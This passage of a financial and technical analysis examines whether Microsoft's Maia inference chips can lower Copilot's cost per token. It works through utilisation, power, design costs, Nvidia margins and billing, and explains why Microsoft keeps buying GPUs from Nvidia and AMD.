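An idle chip still costs money, so the cost per token also depends on utilisation, the share of a system's capacity that does useful work. With the example model and 32 conversations, a Maia 300 that reached 55% of its peak bandwidth would generate about 3,000 tokens a second, or 10.8 million an hour. The table is based on that rate and on the assumption that an idle chip draws half its full power. It excludes the cost of the building.

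| Utilisation | Tokens per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 10.8 million | $1.08 | $0.10 |
| 75% | 8.1 million | $1.06 | $0.13 |
| 50% | 5.4 million | $1.04 | $0.19 |
| 25% | 2.7 million | $1.02 | $0.38 |

At half utilisation, each token costs almost twice as much, because the hourly cost barely falls. Low utilisation is a risk for Copilot and Teams because people use them mostly during office hours. Microsoft can send some requests to data centres in other time zones, but some customers require it to process their data in their own region.

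When demand is low, Microsoft can use GPUs to train models or rent them to customers. In July, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, described Azure's infrastructure as "pretty fungible", meaning that it can switch between jobs. Maia can do only inference, and only for models that engineers have ported to it. If GPUs are busy 85% of the time, and a Maia chip that does the same work costs 25% less per hour, Maia has to be busy at least 64% of the time to be cheaper per token.

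Agents could help with this. On the July call, Microsoft described Autopilots, a new kind of Copilot agent that runs for a long time without supervision. Such an agent could do some of its work at night, when nobody is waiting for the answer, though its model would have to run on Maia.

### When power is scarce

Electricity is a small part of the cost as long as Microsoft can get all the power it needs. If a site's power supply is fixed and customers want more tokens than the site can produce, better efficiency gives Microsoft more tokens to sell.

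A site with 100 megawatts for its computers and cooling can run about 48,000 of the accelerators in the example. If they are always busy and Microsoft sells their output for $0.20 per million tokens, the site earns about $906 million a year in revenue and spends $70 million on electricity.

Suppose Microsoft installs chips that produce as many tokens for the same price but use 29% less power. If it keeps the same number of chips, it saves $20 million a year on electricity. But the site could now power about 67,000 chips, and installing that many would raise annual sales by $362 million. The extra 19,000 chips would cost $153 million a year, leaving $209 million, more than ten times the electricity saving.

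Microsoft seems to be short of capacity. Hood said in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She had told investors in July that efficiency gains were "quickly monetized" because customers bought the extra capacity within the same quarter.

The shortage also means that Microsoft can lose rental income by using GPUs for Copilot. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, reported in July that Copilot was getting chips before Azure customers. If a GPU costs Microsoft $1.08 an hour and a customer would pay $3 an hour to rent it, Microsoft gives up $3 in sales for every hour it uses that GPU for Copilot. Moving Copilot to Maia would let Microsoft rent out the GPU, but it gains this income only if it installs the Maia chips in addition to the GPUs it would have installed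 anyway.

Power may not be the tightest limit, however. Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter was lower than analysts had predicted, and Herrera reports that Hood said this reflected some late deliveries of capacity from other companies. If packaging or memory limits the number of Maia chips in 2027, Microsoft will benefit more from extra tokens per chip than per megawatt.

### The supplier's margin

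When Microsoft buys an Nvidia GPU, it pays for Nvidia's profit as well as the cost of making the chip. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct costs of its products, was about 73% in the quarter to October 2025, and may have changed since. At that margin, $40,000 of sales would include about $29,000 of gross profit and $11,000 of production costs.

That is only a rough guide to what Microsoft could save. The margin covers all of Nvidia's products, and some of the $40,000 goes to companies that make other parts of the system. Nvidia also uses its gross profit to pay for chip design and software, and Microsoft has to cover those expenses itself for Maia.

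#### Spreading the cost of design

Designing a chip costs Microsoft about the same whether it makes a thousand or a million of them. That cost includes several years of engineers' salaries, design software, prototypes and the patterned masks that a factory uses to print the circuits. The table shows an assumed design cost of $2 billion spread over different numbers of chips.

| Chips made | Design cost per chip | Design cost per hour over five years |
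|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | $40,000 | $0.91 |
| 100,000 | $20,000 | $0.46 |
| 300,000 | $6,700 | $0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | $2,000 | $0.05 |

Suppose a Maia chip and its share of the rack cost $20,000 to make and do the work of a $40,000 GPU system. If Microsoft made 100,000 chips, the design cost would bring the total to $40,000 per chip, and it would save nothing. It would save a third with 300,000 chips, the number in the August reports, and 45% with the million it says it may deploy in 2027.

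The saving depends as much on each chip's output as on its price. If each Maia chip did only 70% as much work as the GPU system, replacing one GPU system would take $31,400 worth of Maia hardware even at a million chips, and the saving would shrink to 21%.

Microsoft also has to pay to design each new generation. If it replaced Maia 300 after making 300,000 of them, it could spread that chip's design cost over only those 300,000. This is a reason to deploy each chip in very large numbers, even if the next one is better.

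#### Costs that remain

Even if it designs its own chip, Microsoft still pays TSMC's margin on the silicon and the memory makers' margin on HBM. Nvidia may pay less for HBM because it orders more. Memory has also become more expensive, which raises the cost of both companies' chips and makes Nvidia's margin a smaller part of the price difference.

Packaging adds another supplier's profit to the cost of the chip. If Microsoft uses an outside company to help design the chip or manage its production, that company will also charge a fee. Engineers have to write and maintain the software too, which costs more per token when few people use the model.

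Microsoft's engineers have tried to keep production costs down. Maia 200 has its network controller on the main die, so servers need no separate network cards for traffic between chips. Dighe and Levin explain that the chip uses ordinary Ethernet switches, which several companies sell, and has spare computing and memory circuits so it can still work with a small defect. It also uses the same rack and power standards as Azure's GPU systems, so Microsoft does not have to prepare special sites.

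Owning the design also makes costs less flexible. In July, Hood said that if demand weakened, Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors, which have fairly short lead times. That is harder with Maia, because Microsoft will have paid for the design before it makes the first chip and may have booked memory and packaging well in advance. If demand fell, the design cost would be spread over fewer chips, so each would cost more.

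### The 30% claim for Maia 200

Guthrie, Dighe and Levin claimed in January that Maia 200 delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware Azure then had. This is Microsoft's main public figure on cost, and it means the same work would cost about 23% less. In the example, the hourly cost would fall from $1.08 to about $0.83 for the same output.

The "dollar" in the claim could mean the purchase price or the full cost of running the system over several years. It probably excludes the cost of design, because Microsoft had reportedly made only tens of thousands of Maia 200 chips by August. If the design had cost $2 billion, spread over 50,000 chips, it would have added $40,000 to each and made a 30% advantage very hard to achieve.

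A 30% gain is modest compared with Nvidia's margin. If Microsoft could get the same output from a system that cost $11,000 instead of $40,000, performance per dollar would rise by about 160%, even after paying for electricity. A gain of only 30% suggests that a Maia 200 does less work than the GPU it replaces, that it costs far more than $11,000, or both. Microsoft may also get large discounts on GPUs. The smaller gain is easier to believe because it doesn't require Maia to match Nvidia's best chip or Microsoft to save the whole of Nvidia's margin.

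Nadella repeated the figure in July, but by then the comparison may have been out of date or about to become so, because Microsoft was preparing to deploy Nvidia's Vera Rubin. If Vera Rubin does 40% more work per dollar than its predecessor, it is cheaper to use than Maia 200. Maia 300 should do much better than Maia 200, but the efficiency figure Microsoft gave Reuters is per megawatt, not per dollar.

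On the July call, Nadella also said that MAI models get 40% better performance per watt on Maia 200, though he gave no baseline. He credited the gain to designing the models and the chip together. This figure is separate from the 40% for Maia 300. Either gain would save less than 5% of the total in the example if it reduced only electricity use.

### Cheaper software and smaller models

Microsoft has other ways to cut the cost of Copilot, and some have given it larger gains than a new chip. In January, Microsoft (2026) reported a 50% increase in throughput, the amount of work its systems complete in a given time, for the OpenAI models behind its Copilots. In April, Microsoft (2026) reported that tuning software and hardware had raised inference throughput by 40% for Copilot's most-used models. By July, throughput for Copilot work had quadrupled since the start of the year. AlphaSense's *Microsoft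 Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October earnings call, reports a further rise of more than 50% in the September quarter.

These figures probably overlap, so they shouldn't all be multiplied together. Getting four times as much work from the same hardware would cut the cost per unit of work by 75%, compared with 23% from Maia 200's claimed advantage. Nadella credited silicon, systems and software together for improvements of this kind, so Maia may have contributed to the fourfold gain. It is unlikely to account for most of it, because Copilot's use of Maia was still limited in October.

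Smaller models can save even more. Nadella said in July that MAI-Image-2.5 had cut GPU costs in PowerPoint by up to 84%, and that a new voice model had cut them by 89% in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software. He described these as GPU costs, so the savings came from changing the model.

If a task cost $1.00 with the old model, an 84% reduction lowers the cost to $0.16. Moving the task to hardware with 30% better performance per dollar lowers it to $0.12, so the chip saves only $0.04 of the original dollar. Maia can still save a lot of money on expensive models that Microsoft cannot replace with small ones, but many of those belong to OpenAI or Anthropic.

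### Microsoft's spending and margins

Microsoft's capital expenditure, its spending on assets it will use for years, such as buildings and chips, was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026. 陆 reports that about three quarters went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs (general-purpose processors) and GPUs. That is about $34 billion, up from $27 billion in the June quarter, when short-lived assets made up about two thirds of the $41 billion total.

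Because these amounts are so large, even a small saving per chip is attractive. But they also cover processors that Maia cannot replace, such as CPUs and the GPUs that Microsoft uses for training.

Savings on chips raise profit gradually, because companies charge the cost of an asset against profit over its useful life. If Microsoft spread the $34 billion over five years, it would charge about $1.7 billion each quarter. A cheaper chip in 2027 would reduce cash spending immediately, but the benefit to profit would be spread out until 2032.

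#### $170 billion or $175 billion

Reports of Microsoft's capital spending for all of 2026 differ because the forecast changed. On 12 October, Reuters wrote that Microsoft expected to spend more than $175 billion, a figure that comes from the July call, when Hood said "approximately $175 billion". On 28 October she lowered the forecast to about $170 billion, as Herrera and AlphaSense report.

The July figure was itself a reduction due to accounting. Spreading the cost of a data centre over 25 years means that more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases, which are not included in capital expenditure. Hood said the company's investment plans for 2026 were otherwise unchanged.

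The October reduction probably reflects late deliveries. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than it had forecast for the September quarter, which matches the cut in the annual forecast. AlphaSense reports that Microsoft expects spending to speed up in the first half of 2027 as the delayed capacity arrives. Neither reduction is evidence that Maia has already saved money.

#### How much Maia could add to the margin

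Microsoft's earnings release *FY27 Q1* reports revenue of $63.9 billion for Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure and the business versions of Office and Copilot. Microsoft Cloud's gross margin was 66%, according to AlphaSense, so the direct costs of running these services were about $21.7 billion for the quarter.

If a million Maia chips each saved $18,000 compared with GPUs, as in the best case above, Microsoft would save $18 billion over five years, or $0.9 billion a quarter. This would raise the cloud margin by about 1.4 percentage points at the September quarter's revenue. Revenue would probably be much higher by the time a million chips were in service, which would make the effect on the margin smaller.

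Other changes could easily hide a gain of that size. The cloud margin was 65% in the June quarter, and Microsoft expected it to return to about 65% in the December quarter. AlphaSense attributes the pressure on the margin to Azure, which is growing faster than the rest of the cloud business and earns a lower margin. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, puts Azure's revenue at $33.17 billion, already more than half of the cloud total. Maia could therefore save Microsoft billions of dollars even while the reported margin falls.

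Executives have said little about how Maia affects profit. When an analyst asked in January what Maia 200 would do to inference costs and gross margin, Microsoft said the chip could lower the total cost of new AI workloads, and that it would keep working with Nvidia and AMD to stay flexible. StatementDog's summary includes no margin target. In July, Nadella gave the 30% figure and said that Maia 200 was running both OpenAI and MAI models. AlphaSense's summary of the October call, held two weeks after the launch of Maia 300, mentions Maia only as one of the systems Microsoft is using to expand its infrastructure, alongside Nvidia's and AMD's.

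### Who keeps the saving

A lower cost per token benefits Microsoft, its customers or both, depending on how the company charges for its products. Microsoft 365 Copilot began as a subscription with a fixed monthly price for each user, or seat. By July it had more than 30 million paid seats, up from 20 million a quarter earlier, according to Herrera.

When the price per seat is fixed, Microsoft keeps any saving until it lowers the price or offers more for the same money. Suppose a customer pays $30 a month for a seat and the AI behind it costs Microsoft $10. If Maia cuts Microsoft's cost by 23%, Microsoft keeps an extra $2.30 per seat each month, or about $830 million a year across 30 million seats.

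But a fixed price also leaves Microsoft to pay for any extra use. Nadella said in July that the number of Copilot conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. If the cost per seat also doubled, from $10 to $20, Maia would reduce it only to $15.40, and Microsoft would still earn less per seat than before. Cowork makes this worse, because a single assignment can use as many tokens as hundreds of questions.

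Microsoft has therefore started to charge for heavy use as well. With usage-based billing, customers spend credits when agents do work that their subscription doesn't cover. The company introduced it for GitHub Copilot in June and for Cowork in July. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the September quarter.

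Microsoft also planned to turn on this billing by default from 1 December for Copilot Business, the version for companies with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and a customer can have it set to zero to avoid the extra charges.

GitHub Copilot's new billing shows that pricing can improve margins without a new chip. On the July call, Hood said that heavier use of the product had reduced margins, but that they improved during the June quarter after the new billing began. Microsoft had not scheduled GitHub Copilot's move to Maia for that quarter, so the new billing explains the improvement better than cheaper hardware does.

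Usage-based billing doesn't automatically pass savings on to customers. Suppose an agent's task costs Microsoft $1.00 and the customer pays $2.00 in credits. If Maia lowers the cost to $0.77, Microsoft can keep the price at $2.00 and earn $1.23 per task instead of $1.00. If it cuts the price to $1.77, the customer gets the whole saving. It could also cut the price by 23%, to $1.54, but would then have to sell 30% more tasks to earn the same total profit as before Maia.

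Customers may find it hard to tell which of these has happened. Microsoft sets the price of a credit and how many credits a task uses, and it often chooses the model. Millward reports that 90% of Copilot queries used an automatic mode that picks a model for each task. Microsoft can therefore move a query to a cheaper model or chip without changing what the customer pays.

In the long run, competition will probably decide how much of any savings customers get. They can buy similar agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are also trying to lower their costs. For now, the shortage of capacity gives Microsoft little reason to cut prices. AlphaSense reports that Foundry, where businesses pay for the models they use, earned more revenue per token in the September quarter, even as Microsoft made its GPUs more efficient.

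## What Microsoft will still buy from Nvidia and others

Nvidia's GPUs were still doing most of Microsoft's inference when the company announced its plan in October 2026, according to a brief that the Chinese news site Sina Finance published the same day. The brief gives no percentage and doesn't name its source. The claim is easy to believe, though, because the Maia 200 chips reportedly made by August would draw about 60 megawatts, while Fairwater, a single Microsoft AI data centre, is meant to grow to two gigawatts, as Millward reported in October 2025.

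### Work that stays on GPUs

Microsoft will still need GPUs for training. It designed Maia 200 and Maia 300 for inference. Engineers usually train models at 8 or 16 bits per number, because rounding to 4 bits can erase the small adjustments that training depends on. At 16 bits, Maia 200's peak is about 1.3 quadrillion operations per second. Maia 100's was 0.8 quadrillion, according to a post on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, so the peak rose by only about 60% between the two chips, while memory bandwidth almost quadrupled.

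Microsoft also trains its own models. It said in August 2025 that it had trained MAI-1-preview, an early model, on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Microsoft has to train each new MAI model before running it on Maia, so a successful MAI programme would increase demand for GPUs as well as for Maia.

Azure's customers are another large source of demand. Microsoft reports $677 billion of commercial contracts that it has signed but not yet delivered, 73% more than a year earlier. That total includes office software and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, but some of the AI contracts are tied to particular hardware. Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, starting with Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. Amy Hood told analysts a month earlier that Microsoft buys GPUs and other short-lived equipment to match the length of customers' contracts,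 Millward reports. Microsoft can't easily replace those GPUs with Maia chips partway through a contract.

Many customers have also written software for Nvidia's CUDA. Chhabra, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, says CUDA and Maia's software kit may not be compatible, so anyone moving software from one to the other has to check that it works. Another analyst in the same article expects some Azure customers to want Maia anyway, because it will probably cost much less to rent than Nvidia's GPUs.

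It is unclear whether cloud customers can rent Maia 200 yet. *Microsoft Brings Maia 200 Accelerators Online in Azure* (Carroll, 2026) presented the chip in January as another option for them, but Bloomberg could give no date. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, thinks Maia 200 is most useful to customers who run their own custom models. Those customers would have to port their models themselves.

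Even inside Copilot, some work will stay on GPUs because some models have no Maia version. Daily peaks in demand are another reason. Suppose Copilot needs 100 units of computing during eight busy hours and 40 units during the other sixteen. With 40 units of Maia capacity, the chips are always busy and do two thirds of the day's work. With 100 units they could do all of it, but the extra 60 would be busy only a third of the time. In the earlier cost example, a Maia chip had to be busy at least 64% of the time to be cheaper than a GPU. On those numbers, the cheapest arrangement leaves a third of Copilot's work on GPUs, even if every model can run on Maia.

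GPUs also help when use rises unexpectedly, for instance after the launch of a popular feature. Microsoft can take them from less urgent jobs or rent more from other companies, none of which has Maia chips to rent out.

### What Microsoft has ordered and rented

Satya Nadella said in January 2026, days after the launch of Maia 200, that Microsoft would keep buying chips from Nvidia and AMD (Çıtak, 2026, *Microsoft will continue buying from Nvidia despite custom chip launch*). He reasoned that being able to make its own parts didn't mean Microsoft should use only those (Inside Telecom, *Microsoft Launches Maia 200 Chips to Cut Costs*).

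Microsoft has since acted in line with that statement. On the July earnings call, it said it would be among the first cloud providers to install both Vera Rubin and Helios, AMD's competing rack system. Five days before the Maia 300 announcement, it presented Windows PCs that use Nvidia's new RTX Spark chips, according to Reuters.

Microsoft also rents GPUs from specialist data-centre companies. One of them, Nscale, is supplying the 30,000 or more Rubin GPUs in Norway and is Microsoft's partner for a British supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia GPUs. The supercomputer is part of a $30 billion investment in Britain from 2025 to 2028, according to a Microsoft announcement reproduced in invest24's *MSFT*, a company news feed. Two other such companies, Nebius and IREN, announced contracts with Microsoft in autumn 2025, worth $17.4 billion and $9.7 billion respectively and each lasting about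 five years. Microsoft will therefore be paying for rented GPUs until around 2030, however well Maia 300 performs.

These deals look small compared with a million Maia chips. Each Maia 300 has about 80% of a Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth, so by that rough measure a million of them could do the decode work of 800,000 Rubins, about 15 times the number in the two Nscale projects. At the $40,000 per accelerator assumed earlier, 800,000 GPU systems would cost $32 billion, though Rubin may well cost more. Losing an order of that size would matter to any supplier, but $32 billion is less than Microsoft spent on short-lived assets in the September quarter.

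Agents will also increase Microsoft's need for CPUs, which do the ordinary computing between calls to a model, such as opening files and running code. On the July call, the company said CPUs are just as important as GPUs for running agents. It uses its own CPU, Cobalt, for both its own services and customers.

### How Maia's share and GPU purchases can rise together

In this invented example, a unit is a fixed amount of computing, and Microsoft's own inference triples in two years.

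| Work, in units | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft's own inference on Maia | 10 | 180 |
| Microsoft's own inference on GPUs | 90 | 120 |
| Training on GPUs | 60 | 120 |
| Azure customers' work on GPUs | 150 | 300 |
| All work on GPUs | 300 | 540 |

Maia's share of Microsoft's own inference rises from 10% to 60%, easily enough to call Maia the primary chip for that work. Yet the amount of that inference done on GPUs still grows by a third, and the total work done on GPUs grows by 80%. Without Maia, GPUs would have to do all 720 units of work in 2028. Nvidia and AMD therefore lose a quarter of the work they might have had, but their business with Microsoft still grows.

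Even if the GPUs' share of Microsoft's own inference falls from 90% to 40%, they will do more work than they do now if total inference grows more than 2.25-fold. That seems likely over two years, given that Copilot's daily users rose more than fivefold in one. But if each new GPU does twice as much work as a current one, Microsoft would need to buy only half as many to add the extra 240 units of work.

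Microsoft also has little reason to retire the GPUs it already owns. In the earlier cost example, a new accelerator costs $1.08 an hour, while one Microsoft has already paid for costs only $0.17 an hour in electricity. Moving Copilot to Maia would therefore free older GPUs for other work. According to the SemiWiki post, Microsoft moved OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to Maia 100 in 2023 to free up GPUs, but Microsoft expected the first Maia 100 deliveries in early 2024, so this was probably a trial. Only a site that has run out of power would have to remove old GPUs to make room for Maia.

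Chhabra told TechTarget that it is hard to know whether Maia will leave Microsoft with more GPUs to rent out, because none of the largest cloud companies publishes figures on how it uses its chips.

### Google and Amazon started earlier

Google and Amazon have gone further than Microsoft with their own AI chips. Google began using its tensor processing unit (TPU) in 2015. Amazon followed in 2019 with Inferentia and later added Trainium, which it now uses for both training and inference.

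| | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium | Microsoft Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Training and inference | Training and inference | Inference |
| Known share of own AI work | All of Gemini 2.0 (2024) | Most use of Bedrock (2025) | Part of Copilot (2026) |
| Large outside user | Anthropic | Anthropic | None confirmed |

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in December 2024 that the company's TPUs had done all the training and inference for the Gemini 2.0 models. A year later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company had more than a million Trainium2 chips in production and that they handled most of the use of Bedrock, Amazon's counterpart to Foundry. Neither statement covers all of the company's AI work, and the share that each company's own chips handle today is unconfirmed. Still, the statements show that a cloud company can run a major AI service mainly on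 its own chips, as Microsoft hopes to do. Google and Amazon also still buy Nvidia's GPUs, largely to rent them to customers. This is the best evidence that Microsoft will keep buying them too.

Amazon claims savings similar to Microsoft's. When it launched its Trainium2 servers in December 2024, it said they offered 30 to 40% better price-performance than its GPU servers of the time. Unlike Microsoft's 30% figure for Maia 200, Amazon's depends on the rental prices it sets, so a customer's saving might come from a cheaper chip or from Amazon taking a smaller profit.

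Anthropic is the most important outside customer for both Amazon's and Google's chips. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic has deals to use one million Trainium chips and TPUs and is also building its own chip team. The same article says the Maia line is widely seen as less mature than its rivals. Directions on Microsoft calls Maia 200 technically competitive with Google's and Amazon's chips, and HotHardware finds its 8-bit performance apparently level with or ahead of Google's TPU v7. These judgements are compatible because a good chip can still lack the software, production record and customers of an older programme.

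Like its rivals, Microsoft owns both its products and its data centres, but it doesn't own most of the leading models behind Copilot. Google can plan Gemini and the next TPU together. *Microsoft's AI Power Play* (Costa, 2026) describes a similar feedback loop at Microsoft, in which the model teams find ways to make inference cheaper and the chip designers build them into the next Maia. That loop works best for MAI models, so its value depends on how much of Copilot's work runs on them.

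Microsoft trains on GPUs, so it has to port every model, including its own, to Maia before serving it there. Google doesn't have to do this for models it trained on TPUs, because they already have software for those chips.

The lack of outside customers matters less for the October promise, which covers only Microsoft's products. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) is reportedly planning to significantly increase production* describes a common pattern in which cloud companies first use their chips for their own work, then face the harder job of persuading customers to leave Nvidia's software. If Anthropic ported Claude to Maia, as Microsoft reportedly hopes, Microsoft could gain an outside customer and also use that version of Claude in Cowork. Anthropic is better prepared for this than most customers because it already runs Claude on Trainium and TPUs.

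Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's work give it an unusual advantage. In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled a chip it had designed with Broadcom, an American chip company. Nadella had said in November 2025 that Microsoft would first build what OpenAI designed and then extend it, according to Fortune's *Microsoft will use OpenAI custom chip effort to inform its own* (2025). Fortune reports that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research ends in 2030, so that access could help with one or two generations after Maia 300.

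### A weaker Nvidia or a better bargain

Reuters describes Maia 300 as part of a "flurry of custom chips" from cloud companies and AI developers that want to loosen Nvidia's hold on the market. McCallion says Nvidia's customers are becoming its competitors. This threatens Nvidia because the work that is moving involves a few models handling huge volumes, where CUDA protects it least. If Microsoft, Google and Amazon all move that work to their own chips, Nvidia will depend more on training and on smaller customers.

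Costa doubts that Microsoft wants to replace Nvidia. He argues that Microsoft wants to control the cost and design of its AI without tying itself to one supplier, and that Nvidia remains central because its software is mature and Azure's customers need many kinds of hardware. In his view, Microsoft would use Maia for familiar work at large scale and Nvidia's chips where the software is worth the higher price. The SemiWiki post similarly predicts that the mix of chips in Microsoft's data centres will change but that Nvidia's and AMD's will remain.

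Maia could save Microsoft money on these GPUs too. Suppose $20 billion of the $34 billion that Microsoft spent on short-lived assets in the September quarter went on GPUs, and that Microsoft could get a 5% discount by threatening to move work to Maia. It would save $1 billion a quarter, slightly more than the $0.9 billion that a million Maia chips would save in the best case calculated earlier. Microsoft could get the discount long before it had installed a million Maia chips, as long as Nvidia believed it could install that many.

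This pressure is limited because Microsoft can't credibly threaten to move its training or its CUDA customers to Maia, and Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while other buyers want all the GPUs it can make. SiliconANGLE (2026) described Nvidia's GPUs in January as expensive and in extremely high demand, so Microsoft might gain more from earlier deliveries than from a lower price. Microsoft also already has some bargaining power from AMD's chips, which it doesn't have to pay to design.

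In 2027, Maia chips will probably add to Microsoft's GPU purchases rather than replace them. Microsoft can't meet all its demand, is still signing deals for new GPUs, and has announced no cut in its orders. Maia is more likely to weaken Nvidia over a longer period, because each generation that works well makes Microsoft's threat to leave more believable. Nvidia's sales may not show the change, since they can grow even as it loses market share. Its gross margin would be a better sign, because customers with a real alternative should eventually pay less.

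#### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia made its general case for GPUs over custom chips in a post on X in November 2025, when investors were worried about competition from Google's TPUs. It wrote that it was a generation ahead of the industry and offered the only platform that runs every AI model. It argued that custom chips are less versatile than GPUs because companies design them for particular frameworks or functions. Whether Nvidia has responded to the October plan is unconfirmed.

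This argument is strongest when models change in unexpected ways. Developers usually try new model designs on GPUs first, so the GPU software for them exists first. If a new type of model became popular in 2028 and relied on operations that Maia 300 does slowly, Microsoft might need months to write good kernels, or have to wait for the next chip. HotHardware calls Nvidia's Blackwell the gold standard for a mixture of training and inference.

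Google has kept its custom chips suited to new kinds of models by redesigning them. It built its first TPU two years before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and later generations of the TPU run transformers well. Microsoft would also have to design new chips if models moved away from what Maia 300 does best. In the meantime, it can run established models on Maia and keep buying enough Nvidia GPUs for new ones, so the versatility of those GPUs is a weak reason to use them for everything.

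### The suppliers behind every chip

Maia gives Microsoft a second source of chip designs but not of manufacturing. TSMC makes Maia as well as Nvidia's and AMD's leading GPUs, so a disaster that stopped its factories in Taiwan would disrupt the supply of all of them. Maia also leaves Microsoft more exposed in one respect, because Nvidia reserves the factory capacity and memory for the GPUs it sells, while Microsoft has to compete for them itself to make Maia.

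Microsoft's other businesses also depend on the memory makers. Its sales of devices and Windows licences fell by 22% in the September quarter, and Wheatley reports that Nadella blamed higher PC prices, caused by the rising cost of memory and storage. Replacing a GPU with a Maia 300 does not reduce this dependence, because the chip has as much high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's Rubin.
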